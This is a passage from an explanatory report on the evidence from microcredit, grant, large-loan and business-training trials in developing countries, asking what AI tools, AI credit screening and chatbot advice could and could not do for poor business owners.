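| 10,000 | 10,340 | 8,100 | 12,300 |
| 20,000 | 20,340 | 24,100 | 28,300 |

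The owner with 20,000 rupees would use the better method even without a loan, and a loan makes the business bigger. The owner with 10,000 is stuck without one. The researchers estimate that the better method becomes worthwhile for someone using only their own money at about 13,500 rupees. The simple method adds about 340 rupees a year, so this owner would need about ten years to get there, even if they saved all of it. Most people would rather spend the gain, so they stay below the threshold, in a poverty trap. The owner with 5,000 rupees is also in the trap, but a loan of 12,000 isn't enough to get them out.

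The same arithmetic explains why four years of credit could make a lasting difference when two could not. Suppose an owner starts with 8,000 rupees, borrows 12,000 every year and reinvests everything. After two years, they have about 10,900 rupees and have to go back to the simple method if credit disappears. After four years, they have about 18,200 and can continue without a lender.

Banerjee and colleagues estimate that 33% of the existing owners were too poor to escape the trap even with microcredit, 37% could escape with its help, and 30% were already out of it. In their simulation, the owners who escaped accounted for 73% of the gain in business capital and 68% of the gain in revenue. The model also predicted an average gain in capital of about 8,100 rupees after six years, close to the measured gain of 7,300, although the researchers had estimated the two methods using only data from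 the first two years.

Owners' borrowing from relatives, suppliers and moneylenders is also evidence for the trap. Existing owners in the neighbourhoods with earlier access to microcredit borrowed about 8,900 rupees more for business from these sources after two years, and about 12,100 more after six. Other households did not increase their business borrowing significantly. Owners who could have reached the better method without microcredit would already have been borrowing all they could, because the returns were so high. Owners in the trap had no reason to borrow more until microcredit covered part of the cost, because the extra money alone wouldn't have paid for the better method.

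The estimate of the fixed cost is very rough, though. It comes from a small sample of young businesses, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 100 to 14,400 rupees. If the true cost were near the bottom of that range, there would be hardly any trap. The researchers also say they cannot rule out every other explanation of the borrowing pattern.

If the model is right, AI could help some owners adopt the better method by reducing its fixed cost. The money an owner needs falls in proportion to that cost, so cutting the cost by a quarter would reduce the threshold from 13,500 rupees to about 10,100. But the researchers' examples of what owners need are a shopfront, a piece of equipment and a first employee, and AI can't supply the first two. They also suggest the obstacle could be new management practices that take time to learn before they bring benefits, and AI might help more with those.

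### Larger loans in Egypt

Small loans may be too small for some owners. In *Big Loans to Small Businesses*, Bryan, Karlan and Osman (2023) tested larger ones with the Alexandria Business Association, a large Egyptian microlender. Loan officers nominated clients they thought could handle a much larger loan, and the lender accepted only those who had repaid at least three loans. A lottery then offered some of the 1,004 borrowers a loan four times the size of their last one, and the others a loan twice the size. In an earlier draft, Bryan and colleagues calculated that the larger loans were 2.5 to 15 times the size of those in the seven microcredit trials, after adjusting for local prices.

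These borrowers were very different from people starting a first business. On average, they had been in business for 12 years and made about 6,800 Egyptian pounds ($525) a month.

The larger loans raised average monthly profit by 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of about 5% to an increase of about 23%. Every borrower in both groups eventually repaid, but 63% of those with larger loans made every payment on time, compared with 76% of the others.

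Before the lottery, the researchers asked borrowers how far they agreed with 50 statements about their personality, tested their reasoning, memory and financial knowledge, and asked about their attitude to risk. Bryan and colleagues used machine learning to look for patterns in the answers. An algorithm used one part of the sample to find which answers went with a larger effect of the loan, then ranked the people in the other part by their predicted gain. The researchers divided these people into four equal groups and, within each, compared borrowers offered a larger loan with those offered a smaller one.

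In the quarter of borrowers with the highest predicted gains, the larger loans raised profits by 55% of the control group's average. In the quarter with the lowest, they reduced profits by 52%. The confidence intervals are wide, at about 14% to 96% for the gain and 7% to 97% for the loss. The top group also spent 47% more on their households, while the bottom group cut more than two employees on average. When the researchers used only data lenders normally collect, such as sales, age and education, they found no significant differences between borrowers in the loans' effects.

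The bottom group had done better than the top group with smaller loans, so a lender who rewards success by lending more would tend to pick the people whom a bigger loan harms. The loan officers' opinions would not have corrected this. Asked about 293 of the borrowers, the officers expected a larger loan to raise the risk of default by nearly 45% for the top group but only 25% for the bottom group. They expected the top group to increase their sales more, but most of the officers' pay was a bonus, which they lost entirely if repayment fell below 97%. After the trial, the lender changed the bonus to reflect the profitability of each officer's whole portfolio.

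Bryan and colleagues think borrowers in the bottom group were too optimistic. These borrowers were more likely to agree with statements such as "I tend to act first and worry about consequences later." In the researchers' account, optimists with a small loan take more risks than other people, and those risks often pay off. A larger loan lets them take risks so big that they lose money on average. The borrowers' answers are consistent with this account, but the researchers couldn't test whether the returns to risk fall in this way. They acknowledge that overconfidence or a taste for risk could produce the same pattern.

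### What AI could change about lending

In the Egyptian project, a lottery allocated the larger loans, and the researchers worked out afterwards who had benefited. They estimate that lending only to the borrowers likely to benefit would have increased the gain in monthly profit by about 46 percentage points, but they did not run a trial of lending this way. Marsheck therefore overstates what the project did in *AI for social good*, an article for J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials. The article describes the project as an AI-based credit scoring system that helped lenders allocate larger loans.

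Still, AI could most plausibly help with small loans by making it cheaper to screen borrowers. Microlenders do little screening because each loan is too small to justify much work, and they often offer everyone in a group about the same amount. The Hyderabad team suggested in VoxDev that digital payment records, information from peers and remote sensing could help lenders find the owners who would make the best use of larger loans. If AI did this cheaply, someone with 5,000 rupees and a good business might get a loan big enough to escape the trap.

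But a lender would have to want to find the borrowers who would gain. Ordinary credit scores predict repayment, and a lender in Egypt could not have used them to tell who gained, because even the people whose profits fell by half repaid. Borrowers there can go to prison for default, though the lender had agreed not to pursue this for anyone in the trial. Over two years, the lender also collected an average of 193 pounds more in late fees from borrowers offered a larger loan. A lender that cares only about its own returns could therefore use AI to make profitable loans that leave some borrowers poorer. To predict who gains, a lender would also need to vary loan sizes at random for a while, because ordinary records show how people did with the loan they got, but not how they would have done with another.

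The personality questions may also work less well if the answers affect lending decisions. In the trial, interviewers told borrowers that their answers would not. If the answers did matter, optimists would have a reason to sound cautious, and a chatbot could coach them. Bryan and colleagues had hoped to use answers from later surveys as well, but people's answers changed too much over time. Marsheck also warns that systems like these can reinforce biases against marginalized groups, depending on how developers train them.

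Even an accurate and fair system would turn down many of the people whom Cuban and others hope AI will help. In Hyderabad, the clearest sign that someone would gain from a loan was that they already had a business, which a warehouse worker hoping to start one lacks. Many borrowers weren't trying to start a business. Two years after Spandana arrived, only about half of microcredit borrowers had one, and 63% of those had spent some of the loan on it, so fewer than a third of all borrowers had put any of the money into a business.

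## Cash and equipment grants in poor countries

Even a capable owner may gain little from a loan, because the owner has to earn more than the interest, and soon. Repayments on a microloan can start within two weeks, so someone who could double a stall's profits in a year with more stock might sensibly refuse one. A grant has no interest or repayments. Low take-up is also much less of a problem with grants, because almost everyone accepts free money, so the effect of offering a grant is close to the effect of the money itself.

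McKenzie (2017), in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, explains that, in theory, if owners could borrow as much as they wanted, every business would already be the size that suited its owner's talent, so a grant would make the owner richer but leave the business the same size. If the business does grow, and keeps its new size after the money stops, a lack of money was probably holding it back. The test isn't perfect, since a grant also leaves the owner with less to lose if the business fails.

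### A hundred dollars in Sri Lanka

In *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises* (2008), de Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff gave grants to very small businesses in southern Sri Lanka. The 408 businesses in the study had no paid employees and less than about $1,000 in capital, excluding land and buildings. Half were shops, mostly small groceries, and the others made or repaired things such as clothes, lace and bicycles. The median owner had about $180 in stock and equipment and earned about $30 a month.

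A lottery picked 228 owners to receive about $100 or $200. Half of them got cash. The others chose equipment or stock, and a research assistant went to the market with them and paid for it. The researchers then surveyed everyone every three months until April 2007.

Each 10,000 rupees ($100) in grants raised monthly profit by an average of 541 rupees, enough to recover the grant in about a year and a half. The gain was nearly as large in the second year after the grant as in the first. The $100 grants raised profit by 760 rupees a month and the $200 grants by 900, so the second $100 may have added little, though the trial was too small to be sure.

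De Mel and colleagues made two adjustments to turn this into a return on capital. Each 100 rupees of grant added only about 91 rupees of capital to the business, which implies a return of roughly 5.9% a month (5.4 ÷ 0.91). Some owners also worked longer hours after the grant, so part of their extra profit was pay for that work. After subtracting it, the researchers estimated a return of 4.6% to 5.3% a month, or 55% to 63% a year. Lenders were charging 12% to 20% a year after inflation.

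Owners who could borrow freely would have kept adding stock until the return fell to the interest rate, so these owners must have been unable to borrow or afraid of the risk. If they couldn't borrow, the grant should help most where the owner is able and the household has little money. If they were afraid, the biggest gains should go to cautious owners and those with unpredictable sales.

The results fit the credit explanation. Each extra year of schooling added about 156 rupees a month to the gain from a 10,000-rupee grant, and each extra digit an owner could repeat in a memory test added 380 rupees. Owners in poorer households also gained more, while owners' caution and unpredictable sales made no clear difference. Evans and Jovanovic's model predicts the same pattern.

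De Mel and colleagues used these traits to predict each owner's return. The average return was high, but the predicted return was below the market interest rate for about 60% of the women and just over 20% of the men. A loan at that rate would therefore have left about two in five owners worse off, even though the average owner could have repaid it easily.

The gains sometimes came at the expense of neighbouring businesses. Each grant to another business in the same industry within 500 metres cut an owner's profit by 141 rupees a month. Most of this effect came from businesses that made bamboo products. The government limited the bamboo harvest, and owners with grants apparently bought up the supply.

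### Why women seemed to gain nothing

Men's monthly profits rose by about 7.4% of the grant, and women's did not rise. This surprised de Mel and colleagues, because many people thought women had more trouble borrowing and so had more to gain from a grant.

*Microenterprise Growth and the Flypaper Effect* (Fafchamps, McKenzie and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar trial in Ghana. It covered 793 business owners in Accra and Tema, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Grants and Profit Growth for Men- and Women-Owned Enterprises in Ghana*. The grants were worth about $120, in cash or in goods for the business. Women running subsistence businesses gained nothing from either kind. Women with larger businesses earned more after a grant of goods, but not after cash.

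The title refers to the idea that money sticks where it hits. Someone with a new sack of flour will probably bake with it, while cash can go to school fees or dinner. In an earlier version, *When is capital enough to get female microenterprises growing?* (2011), Fafchamps and colleagues linked the difference more to owners' self-control than to pressure from other people. An AI tool is in some ways an extreme case of a grant in goods, because the recipient can't eat it or easily sell it. But the women with the smallest businesses did not benefit even from goods they had to use in the business.

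*Household Matters* (Bernhardt, Field and colleagues, 2017) gives a different explanation for the missing gains. In the Sri Lankan trial, 48% of the women lived with someone else who ran a business, compared with 29% of the men. A wife who gets $100 may put it into her husband's shop if the shop earns more, and researchers who measure only her business will record no gain. Among women who were the only business owner in their household, grants did raise profits.

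They found the same pattern in Kolkata, India, among women with small loans. A lottery decided whether each group of borrowers had to start repaying after two weeks or two months. Almost three years later, among women who owned the only business in their household, those given two months made 70% to 81% more profit. Where other family members also had businesses, the women given two months made no more profit themselves, but the other businesses, nearly all run by men, made 44% to 50% more.

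These comparisons split the original samples into small groups, so the exact numbers are less reliable than the pattern. In Ghana, women whose relatives also ran businesses earned lower returns than men in the same position, even on grants of goods. But their families often gained even when the women's businesses did not, so a trial that measured only businesses would have missed those gains.

### Gains that fade and gains that grow

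Participants in the Sri Lankan trial already owned businesses, whereas Uganda's government paid people to start them. In 2008, it gave thousands of young people, in groups, about $400 each to set up in skilled trades. Blattman, Fiala and Martinez report in *The Long-Term Impacts of Grants on Poverty* that after four years the grants had raised recipients' working hours by 17% and their earnings by 38%. After nine years, these gains had disappeared. Recipients had stopped adding to their investments, and the control group had caught up by earning more from business and casual work. Recipients were still more likely to work in a skilled trade and owned more durable goods, according to the World Bank's *How long do the effects of cash grants last?* (2019).

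The grant seems to have given young people a head start of some years without raising their long-run income. It may still have been worth the money, since several years of higher earnings can add up to more than $400. But the control group reached the same income without help, which suggests that most of them were not in a poverty trap. AI could have a similar effect. If it lets people afford a business at 23 instead of 28, a survey soon after its release would show many new owners, but a survey years later might show hardly more than there would have been without AI.

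Cash does help poor households more generally. *Unconditional Cash Transfers* (Crosta, Karlan and colleagues, 2024) pooled 115 studies of 72 programmes that gave people money without conditions in low- and middle-income countries. On average, recipients had higher incomes, spent more, owned more and worked more. The researchers report in Ideas for India that both lump sums and regular payments raised income and spending. However, none of the ten outcomes that improved was about a business, so the results are better evidence that cash relieves poverty than that it creates successful business owners.

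In Bangladesh, a single transfer changed some people's lives for at least a decade. *Why do people stay poor?* (Balboni, Bandiera and colleagues, 2021) studies a programme in which the charity BRAC gave very poor rural women an asset, usually a cow. Before the programme, these women mostly did casual work on farms or in other people's homes. MIT News reports that the programme covered 6,000 poor households and offered the asset to half of them.

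Balboni and colleagues followed the households for 11 years. Those that started above a certain level of assets accumulated more and moved from casual work into small livestock businesses. Those below it slid back towards where they had begun.

Banerjee and colleagues described this kind of trap in Hyderabad, where the same loan could help one owner escape but not a poorer one. A cow also needs a shed, feed and sometimes a vet, so a family that owns almost nothing else may have to sell the cow when someone falls ill.

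Balboni and colleagues estimate that almost all of the women were in the wrong work for their abilities before the programme, and that moving them into the right work would be worth far more than it cost. This is hard to reconcile with the Ugandan results unless the two groups differed a great deal, which they probably did. The Ugandan control group could raise its income through casual work and business, while the Bangladeshi households were among the poorest in their villages.

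The type of business may matter too. A Sri Lankan grocer can add stock a few packets at a time, so even small sums earn a good return, but a cow has to be bought whole. De Mel and colleagues also point out that they could not test whether starting a business takes a minimum amount of capital, because everyone in their trial already owned a business. A worker with no savings who wants to open a first business may therefore be more like the Bangladeshi women.

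### Fifty thousand dollars in Nigeria

In 2011, Nigeria's government launched a business plan competition called YouWiN! for people aged 40 or under, with prizes that averaged about $50,000. Almost 24,000 people applied, most of them hoping to start a business. The best 6,000 applicants were invited to a four-day course on writing a business plan, and 4,510 people then submitted one. The best plans won outright. McKenzie ran a lottery among 1,841 of the next best, in which 729 won prizes and the other 1,112 became the control group. The government paid in four instalments and released the last two only when a business had met modest targets for sales and hiring.

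The table shows the results for applicants with new businesses and applicants with existing ones. The last survey took place in 2016, during Nigeria's worst recession in 30 years.

| | New: no prize | New: prize | Existing: no prize | Existing: prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In business after three years | 54% | 91% | 76% | 95% |
| Average workers after three years | 3.8 | 9.0 | 5.6 | 10.0 |
| Ten or more workers after three years | 11% | 34% | 17% | 38% |
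| In business after five years | 53% | 77% | 76% | 86% |
| Average workers after five years | 3.8 | 6.4 | 5.2 | 8.2 |

These are very large effects, and McKenzie attributes them to the money. Winners bought more equipment and stock and hired more people. They did not become more confident or find more mentors, and their business practices barely improved. The control group had taken the same four-day course, so the trial can't show what money would do for people with no training. But among people who could write a decent business plan, lack of capital was clearly a serious obstacle.

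The effect on owners' incomes is less clear. In the second year, winners with new businesses made about $440 a month more than the control group. In the third year the difference was about $130, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about $140 to a gain of about $400. That third-year gain is a monthly return of only about 0.3% of the grant, against 5.4% in Sri Lanka. Much of the benefit probably went to employees. A typical new hire earned about $143 a month, so five extra workers together earned roughly $700, and only 36% of recent hires had come from another job. McKenzie calculates that the programme cost about $8,500 for each job it created. Some of those jobs may have replaced jobs at other firms, which the trial could not measure, though winners were no more likely than other owners to cut their prices.

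The winners also weren't poor by local standards. About 70% of those starting a new business had been to university, around 85% had a computer at home and about half had a freezer. More than half of the people who lost the lottery were running a business three years later anyway, and what the winners did took enough capital for several workers. A worker with $100 in savings and no degree would probably have dropped out long before the lottery.

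### What the money bought, and what AI costs

Suppose that an AI subscription costs $20 a month. The table compares that price with the grants.

| Trial | Grant per person | Months of AI it would buy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | $100 or $200 | 5 or 10 | Profits up by 5.4% of the grant each month, with none of the gain in women's own businesses |
| Ghana | $120 | 6 | Goods raised profits in women's larger businesses, but not in their smallest ones |
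| Uganda | $400 | 20 | Earnings up 38% after four years, with no gain left after nine |
| Nigeria | $50,000 | 2,500 | Far more businesses survived, with about five extra workers each after three years |

A hundred dollars was therefore enough to raise the profits of some existing business owners. A few hundred dollars gave young people a faster start in a trade, and tens of thousands of dollars created firms with employees.

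A $20-a-month AI subscription is expensive for the poorest owners. It would have taken two thirds of the median Sri Lankan owner's profit, although incomes there have risen since 2005. A year's subscription would cost $240, more than the larger grant. If the same owner spent $240 on stock and earned the trial's average return, profit would rise by about $13 a month, and the owner would still have the stock at the end of the year. To match that, the subscription would have to add about $33 a month before its fee, more than the median owner's entire profit.

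A free chatbot avoids this problem, but it can't supply the goods that owners in these trials needed. In Sri Lanka, owners who received goods spent 57% of the money on stock and raw materials, 39% on machinery and equipment, and the rest on building materials. The Bangladeshi women got cows. In Nigeria, the most common new businesses were in agriculture, such as poultry and catfish farms. If AI saves an owner $100 that they were going to spend on a designer, that is as good as a $100 grant. But most owners like these would never have hired a designer, so AI frees little money for stock. AI advice could still help them earn more from the stock they have.

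The comparison is more favorable to AI for some of the Nigerian businesses. About one in six of the winners who already had a business worked in computing, building software and websites or running training courses. People with a laptop and some technical skill might now use a cheap AI tool to do some of the work those owners used grant money to hire people for.

### Picking the people who will gain

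If a few people gain a lot from grants and many gain nothing, a small budget achieves much more when it reaches those few. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) studied whether neighbours know who those people are. They surveyed 1,345 households in nine neighbourhoods on the outskirts of Amravati, a city in Maharashtra, India, according to J-PAL's *Impact of Community Information in Identifying High Ability Microentrepreneurs*. Small business owners ranked one another, and a lottery then gave a third of them $100.

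The average return was 9.4% a month, but owners whose neighbours had ranked them in the top third earned between 24% and 30%. If the top third earned 27%, the other two thirds must have averaged (3 × 9.4 − 27) ÷ 2, or about 0.6% a month. That fits a 2020 version of the paper, in which Hussam and colleagues could not rule out a return of zero for the middle and bottom thirds. In VoxDev's *Allocating capital to microentrepreneurs through community surveys in India*, they calculate that giving the grants to people their neighbours ranked highly would have more than tripled business growth.

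The result has held up so far. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reran the analysis and found one small coding error, which did not change the conclusions. The main findings also held when they treated extreme values and divided up the rankings in other ways.

Hussam and colleagues found a problem similar to the one with personality questions in Egypt. They told half of the people that their rankings would affect who got a grant, and these people distorted their answers to help friends and family. The researchers could correct for much of this by designing the exercise so that people did better by telling the truth. A government that ran the exercise every year would have to maintain those incentives, and people would have a growing reason to look for ways around them.

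Judges did much worse in Nigeria. In *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, McKenzie and Sansone (2019) compared the judges' scores for YouWiN! plans with how the businesses were doing three years later. The scores were unrelated to survival, jobs, sales or profits. Machine learning with much more information about the applicants did not do noticeably better than simple models built by economists, and no method predicted success well. On a World Bank blog, McKenzie adds that men in their thirties with high scores on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed, and that the test alone often predicted success as well as the complicated models.

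Part of the problem is that the judges had already removed most of the weak applicants. Even if scores can't help choose among the 4,510 people who finished a course and wrote a full plan, they may still help narrow down the 24,000 who applied. McKenzie and Sansone also had a different task from the neighbours in Amravati, because they tried to predict whose business would do well, while Hussam and colleagues measured who gained most from the money. The difference matters because someone who would do well without a grant is a poor choice for one.

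Even so, programmes can't reliably choose recipients. In a brief on Ghana, Awadey, Boudreau and Davies (2026) describe a central challenge for governments that give out grants and training: finding owners who are short of money and would also use it well. AI may make the common method of judging business plans less reliable, because a chatbot can now write a polished plan for anyone. Neighbours know things that an application doesn't contain, such as how someone treats customers and whether the shop opens on time, and a better algorithm can't recover them from the form.

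## Business training and human advice

The Nigerian prizewinners bought equipment and hired staff but hardly changed how they ran their businesses. Training programmes instead try to raise the owner's ability, the θ in Evans and Jovanovic's model. *Training Entrepreneurs* (McKenzie, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research in poor countries, reports that governments and aid agencies spend at least $1 billion a year on these programmes and reach four to five million current and would-be owners.

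Business training seems to have plenty to teach microenterprise owners. *Short Messages Fall Short for Micro-Entrepreneurs* (Mehmood, 2024) cites a 2016 national survey in Kenya in which about 79% of microenterprises did no advertising, 70% kept no records and more than 90% ignored competitors' prices when setting their own. More than 90% of the owners had never had any business training.

### What a course teaches and costs

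A typical course puts 15 to 40 people in a classroom for 3 to 12 days. People who want to start a business learn to choose an idea, write a plan, get permits and set prices. Existing owners learn to keep accounts, advertise, manage stock and hire. The best-known course is Start and Improve Your Business, from the International Labour Organization. It costs an average of $177 a person across 18 countries, and participants usually pay about a tenth of that or nothing.

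Business training teaches practices such as record-keeping, which should help owners see which goods make money, order more of them and earn more. But McKenzie and colleagues report that the average owner takes up one or two of the 20 or 30 practices a course may cover. In the first randomized trial, a microlender in Peru offered up to 22 weekly sessions to some of its 4,500 borrowers. The knowledge and some of the practices of those offered training improved, but their revenue did not detectably change.

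### The gain that single trials missed

By 2013, economists had run 13 trials of business training, and only one had found a statistically significant effect on profits. McKenzie and Woodruff (2013) reviewed the trials and thought most of them could not show whether training works, though many readers had concluded that it doesn't. The samples were small, the businesses in them differed greatly, and many people offered training did not attend.

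A standard rule of thumb shows how large a trial has to be. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gain, researchers need roughly this many owners in each group:

16 × (standard deviation of profit ÷ gain)²

Suppose owners earn $100 a month on average, with a standard deviation of $100, and training raises profit by $10. A trial needs 1,600 owners in each group to detect that gain. If only two thirds of the people invited attend, the average gain among those invited falls to $6.67 and the trial needs 3,600 in each group. Researchers need fewer owners if they survey them several times, but most of the early trials had only one follow-up.

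A gain of $10 is also a lot to expect from a week in a classroom. McKenzie points out in the World Bank's *Reassessing the evidence for “business training doesn’t work”* that a year of school raises income by about 7.6% in the average developing country. Five days is about a thirtieth of a school year, so even if training were twenty times as effective per day as school, it would raise profits by only about 5%.

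In *Small business training to improve management practices in developing countries*, McKenzie (2021) pooled the trials to get a more precise estimate. Training raised profits by an average of 10.1% (95% confidence interval 4.1% to 16.1%) and sales by 4.7% (0.2% to 9.2%). In the 2025 review, which adds newer trials, the gains were 10.7% for profits and 4.7% for sales.

These gains are real, but the estimates may be somewhat too high. Researchers often choose the best trainers and supervise them closely, which a national programme might not do. Training also teaches owners to calculate their profit, which may change the profits they report without changing what they earn.

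For someone earning $100 a month, a 10% gain pays back the $177 cost of training within 18 months, which is a good return but only $10 a month. The median owner in the Sri Lankan grant trial earned about $30 a month, so the same percentage gain would be worth about $3 a month. Spending $177 on stock would have added almost $10 a month at that trial's average return. Training therefore looks like a good use of money for a moderately successful business and a rather poor one for the smallest. J-PAL's *Teaching business skills to support microentrepreneurs* concludes that average gains of this size are too small to lift households out of poverty for good.

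Training doesn't create jobs for other people either. Across 21 estimates, the average effect on the number of workers was zero, and the confidence interval ruled out a gain of more than about one job for every 25 businesses.

### Teaching initiative in Togo

Personal initiative training, developed by psychologists, is the most successful alternative to standard training. It spends little time on bookkeeping and instead teaches owners to look for opportunities, learn from setbacks and make their business different from others. In one exercise, owners review their previous working day and ask how tomorrow could be better. They also practise raising money without a loan, for example by asking customers to pay in advance or suppliers for better terms. This could particularly help owners with few savings, because it lets them invest slightly more.

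In Lomé, the capital of Togo, researchers randomly divided 1,500 business owners between personal initiative training, a standard course and a control group. Each course took 36 hours over four weeks, followed by four monthly visits from a trainer, and cost about $750 a person. Over the next two years or so, personal initiative training raised profits by 30%, compared with 11% for the standard course.

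In *Long-Term and Lasting Impacts of Personal Initiative Training on Entrepreneurial Success*, Campos, Frese and colleagues (2025) followed up with the business owners after seven years. Those who had learned personal initiative were earning $91 a month more from their businesses than the control group, a gain of 52%. Their total earnings, including wages, had risen by about as much, so they had not simply given up other work. Campos and colleagues estimate that each person had gained more than $6,900 over the period. The effect of the standard course was about a third as large and could have been due to chance.

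Men and women had gained about equally after two years, but after seven the men had gained more. The men's monthly profits were $148 higher than those of men in the control group, and the women's were a statistically insignificant $39 higher. The men's gains were largest in the top half of the profit distribution. They had also built up far more capital, mostly in machinery, equipment and vehicles.

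Campos and colleagues had not expected this and could not fully explain it. In Sri Lanka and India, some women put extra money into their husbands' shops, but that does not seem to have happened in Togo, since the gap was just as clear in households with only one business. Women may have worked in trades with less room to grow. About 71% of them were in commerce, mostly selling food and clothes, compared with 22% of the men. But men and women worked in such different trades that the researchers could not test this properly. They also had no data on whether women spent the money on their families instead.

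The Togo results are hard to apply to a worker with no business, for two reasons. The women's businesses were typically 11 years old when the trial began, and the men's were eight, so their owners had already survived the years in which many businesses fail. Similar programmes elsewhere have also mostly done worse. Personal initiative training raised profits by about 1% in Ethiopia, and in Jamaica the estimate was negative but extremely imprecise. When McKenzie and colleagues pooled six estimates for this kind of psychological training, including Togo's, profits rose by 14% on average, with a confidence interval from about −1% to 29%. They suspect that the quality of the trainers matters a great deal.

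### Learning a skill or paying someone who has it

An owner whose business needs better advertising can take a course in it or hire someone who is already good at it. *Improving Business Practices and the Boundary of the Entrepreneur* (Anderson and McKenzie, 2022) compared these two approaches in Nigeria, so it is the older trial closest to the question of what AI does for an owner.

They randomly divided 753 firms in Lagos and Abuja into a control group and four groups that received different kinds of help:

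| Help | What the firm received | Cost per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 25 hours of online lessons and 12 days in a classroom | $2,000 |
| Consulting | 88 hours of personal advice over six to nine months | $4,000 |
| Insourcing | A shrinking subsidy to employ a marketing or finance specialist full time | $2,000 |
| Outsourcing | A shrinking subsidy for an outside specialist, about one day a week | $2,000 |

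Training had little effect on the 41 business practices measured. Outsourcing, consulting and insourcing all improved practices, and the improvements lasted at least two years. Outsourcing raised profits by about $100 a month, or roughly a tenth (VoxDev, *Specialised hiring and entrepreneurial success*, 2021). Consulting also raised profits, but cost twice as much as outsourcing. The results for insourcing were too imprecise to tell whether it raised profits as much as the other two or not at all.

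Four in five of the owners who could choose a specialist wanted one in marketing and sales, according to UT Austin News' *Reached Your Entrepreneurial Limit?* (2022). The specialists improved the firms' online advertising and helped them find new products that customers wanted. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, they supplied some judgement about what to do as well as skill at doing it. An AI tool that only writes advertisements would replace just part of their work.

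The owners in this trial were also far from poor. Their firms had 2 to 15 workers and earned about $1,000 a month in profit, and 87% of the owners had a degree, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, which summarises research on business policy. The result suggests that educated owners of growing firms can do well without learning a skill themselves, but it is weaker evidence for a street trader. If a trader earns $30 a month, a 10% rise in profit adds only $3 a month, which would take more than 50 years to repay $2,000. AI could make a marketing specialist's help affordable for that trader, but the gain would still be small.

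About a third of the firms in the two hiring groups kept paying for the same service more than a year after the subsidies ended. McKenzie and colleagues give two reasons why other firms might not. Owners often don't know which specialists are good, and a small firm's profits vary so much from month to month that the owner can't easily tell whether the help worked. If researchers need thousands of firms to detect a 10% gain, one owner has little chance of noticing it. People deciding whether an AI subscription is worth the money will face the same problem.

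Advice can also do harm. Small-scale tailors in Ghana who followed consultants' advice earned less on average in the short term, and they went back to their old methods. The benefits of advice may also end when the advice does. In a trial with 372 women who owned microenterprises in Kenya, meeting a more successful local owner each week for a month raised profits by 20%, while classroom training had no significant effect. The gain had disappeared about a year later, when most of the meetings had stopped. If the women needed someone to consult more than they needed lessons, an adviser who is always available might do better.

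### Lessons by phone

Cheap remote lessons are the closest precedent for AI advice, and people soon stop using them. Mehmood worked with a Kenyan company that teaches business practices through about 150 text messages, in English or Swahili. A chatbot sent the lessons in a fixed order, using stories about fictional business owners, and users had to reply to get the next one. Each additional user cost the company about ten shillings (9 US cents), compared with $177 for the average classroom course.

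A lottery gave the course to 2,820 of 4,700 owners. The other 1,880 received messages that reminded them of their business but included no teaching. After three months, the owners with the course scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on knowledge of good practices and 0.33 higher on using them. Their profits were about 15% higher, though this could have been chance. Mehmood reports in a shorter brief on the trial that among the younger half, profits were 38% higher and sales more than doubled. These owners had used the course more, spent more time on their business and taken out larger loans.

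After twelve months, Mehmood found no effect on knowledge, practices, sales, profits or business survival, even among the younger owners. Everyone had stopped using the lessons within five months. The early gains may also have been partly luck. Mehmood surveyed only about 300 people at three months, compared with 2,780 at twelve, and the estimate that sales doubled is not very reliable because it comes from about half of those 300. Mehmood had also asked social scientists to forecast the twelve-month results, and they expected the owners to use the course more and gain more from it than they did.

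The owners still valued the lessons, though they didn't keep reading them. When Mehmood offered another course, 70% accepted it for free, and about half agreed to pay 20 shillings, twice what it cost to provide. Sign-ups and even payments for an AI tool may therefore be weak evidence that owners will still be using it a year later.

*SMS Training and Micro-Entrepreneurship Performance* is more positive about text lessons. Its trial gave owners of small shops in Kenya the same lessons on coping with financial setbacks, but randomly assigned them to receive the lessons in November 2020 or during the December holidays. The trial therefore tests whether lessons help more at the right moment. An adviser that answers questions as they come up might time its help well.

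Other remote programmes had similar problems, according to McKenzie and colleagues. In Ethiopia, 80% of women offered a course on an app started it but only 22% finished, compared with 71% for the same course in person. Live classes on Zoom kept women in Mexico and Guatemala attending, and their sales rose by 23% in the first two months, but the gain had almost vanished by six months. In Tanzania, researchers sent mobile money agents a daily personal recommendation on how much stock to hold. The agents didn't have to learn anything, but the advice still had no effect.

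Volunteers and professionals abroad can give good advice by video. In Uganda, 930 small business owners took part in a trial of mentoring over Skype, mostly by managers in richer countries. The mentoring raised sales by 28% over two years, and many owners changed what they sold or how they marketed it. The mentors spoke to the same owner every two weeks and fitted their advice to that business, whereas the Kenyan chatbot sent everyone the same lessons in the same order and couldn't answer questions. A modern AI adviser can answer questions, so Mehmood's trial is better evidence about whether owners keep using a remote service than about how good AI advice would be.

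### Lessons that software chose

*Lifting Growth Barriers for New Firms* (Jin and Sun, 2021) describes a training program that reached more than two million new sellers on a large Chinese online marketplace. The training consisted of short practical tasks on topics such as setting up a shop page, marketing and customer service. An algorithm picked tasks for each seller from data on how the shop was doing. Marsheck presents the trial as an early sign that AI could make business support more personal.

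Starting a business on the marketplace was already nearly free. Sellers paid no registration fee and needed only a national identity card, and about 97% of active sellers were sole proprietors. The hard part was attracting customers, who rarely found a new shop among millions of others.

The training raised revenue by 1.7% across all sellers with access to it and by an estimated 6.6% among those who used it. Only 24% used the training within nine months. The trained sellers gained mostly by attracting more visitors, partly because they bought more advertisements and joined more promotions. The share of visitors who bought something didn't clearly rise. Since advertisements cost money, McKenzie and colleagues caution that the sellers' profits may not have risen. Jin and Sun compared sellers who had the training with sellers who did not, so their results can't show how much the software's choice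 of lessons added.

Some of the extra visitors would otherwise have gone to other shops, but Jin and Sun don't think the gain consisted only of sales taken from other businesses. Shoppers who came across a new shop were more likely to buy something than those who saw only established ones, and they asked for refunds no more often. In their model, removing the training would slightly reduce total sales on the marketplace. The marketplace also profited from selling the advertisements, so it had its own reasons to teach sellers to buy them.

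### Who gains

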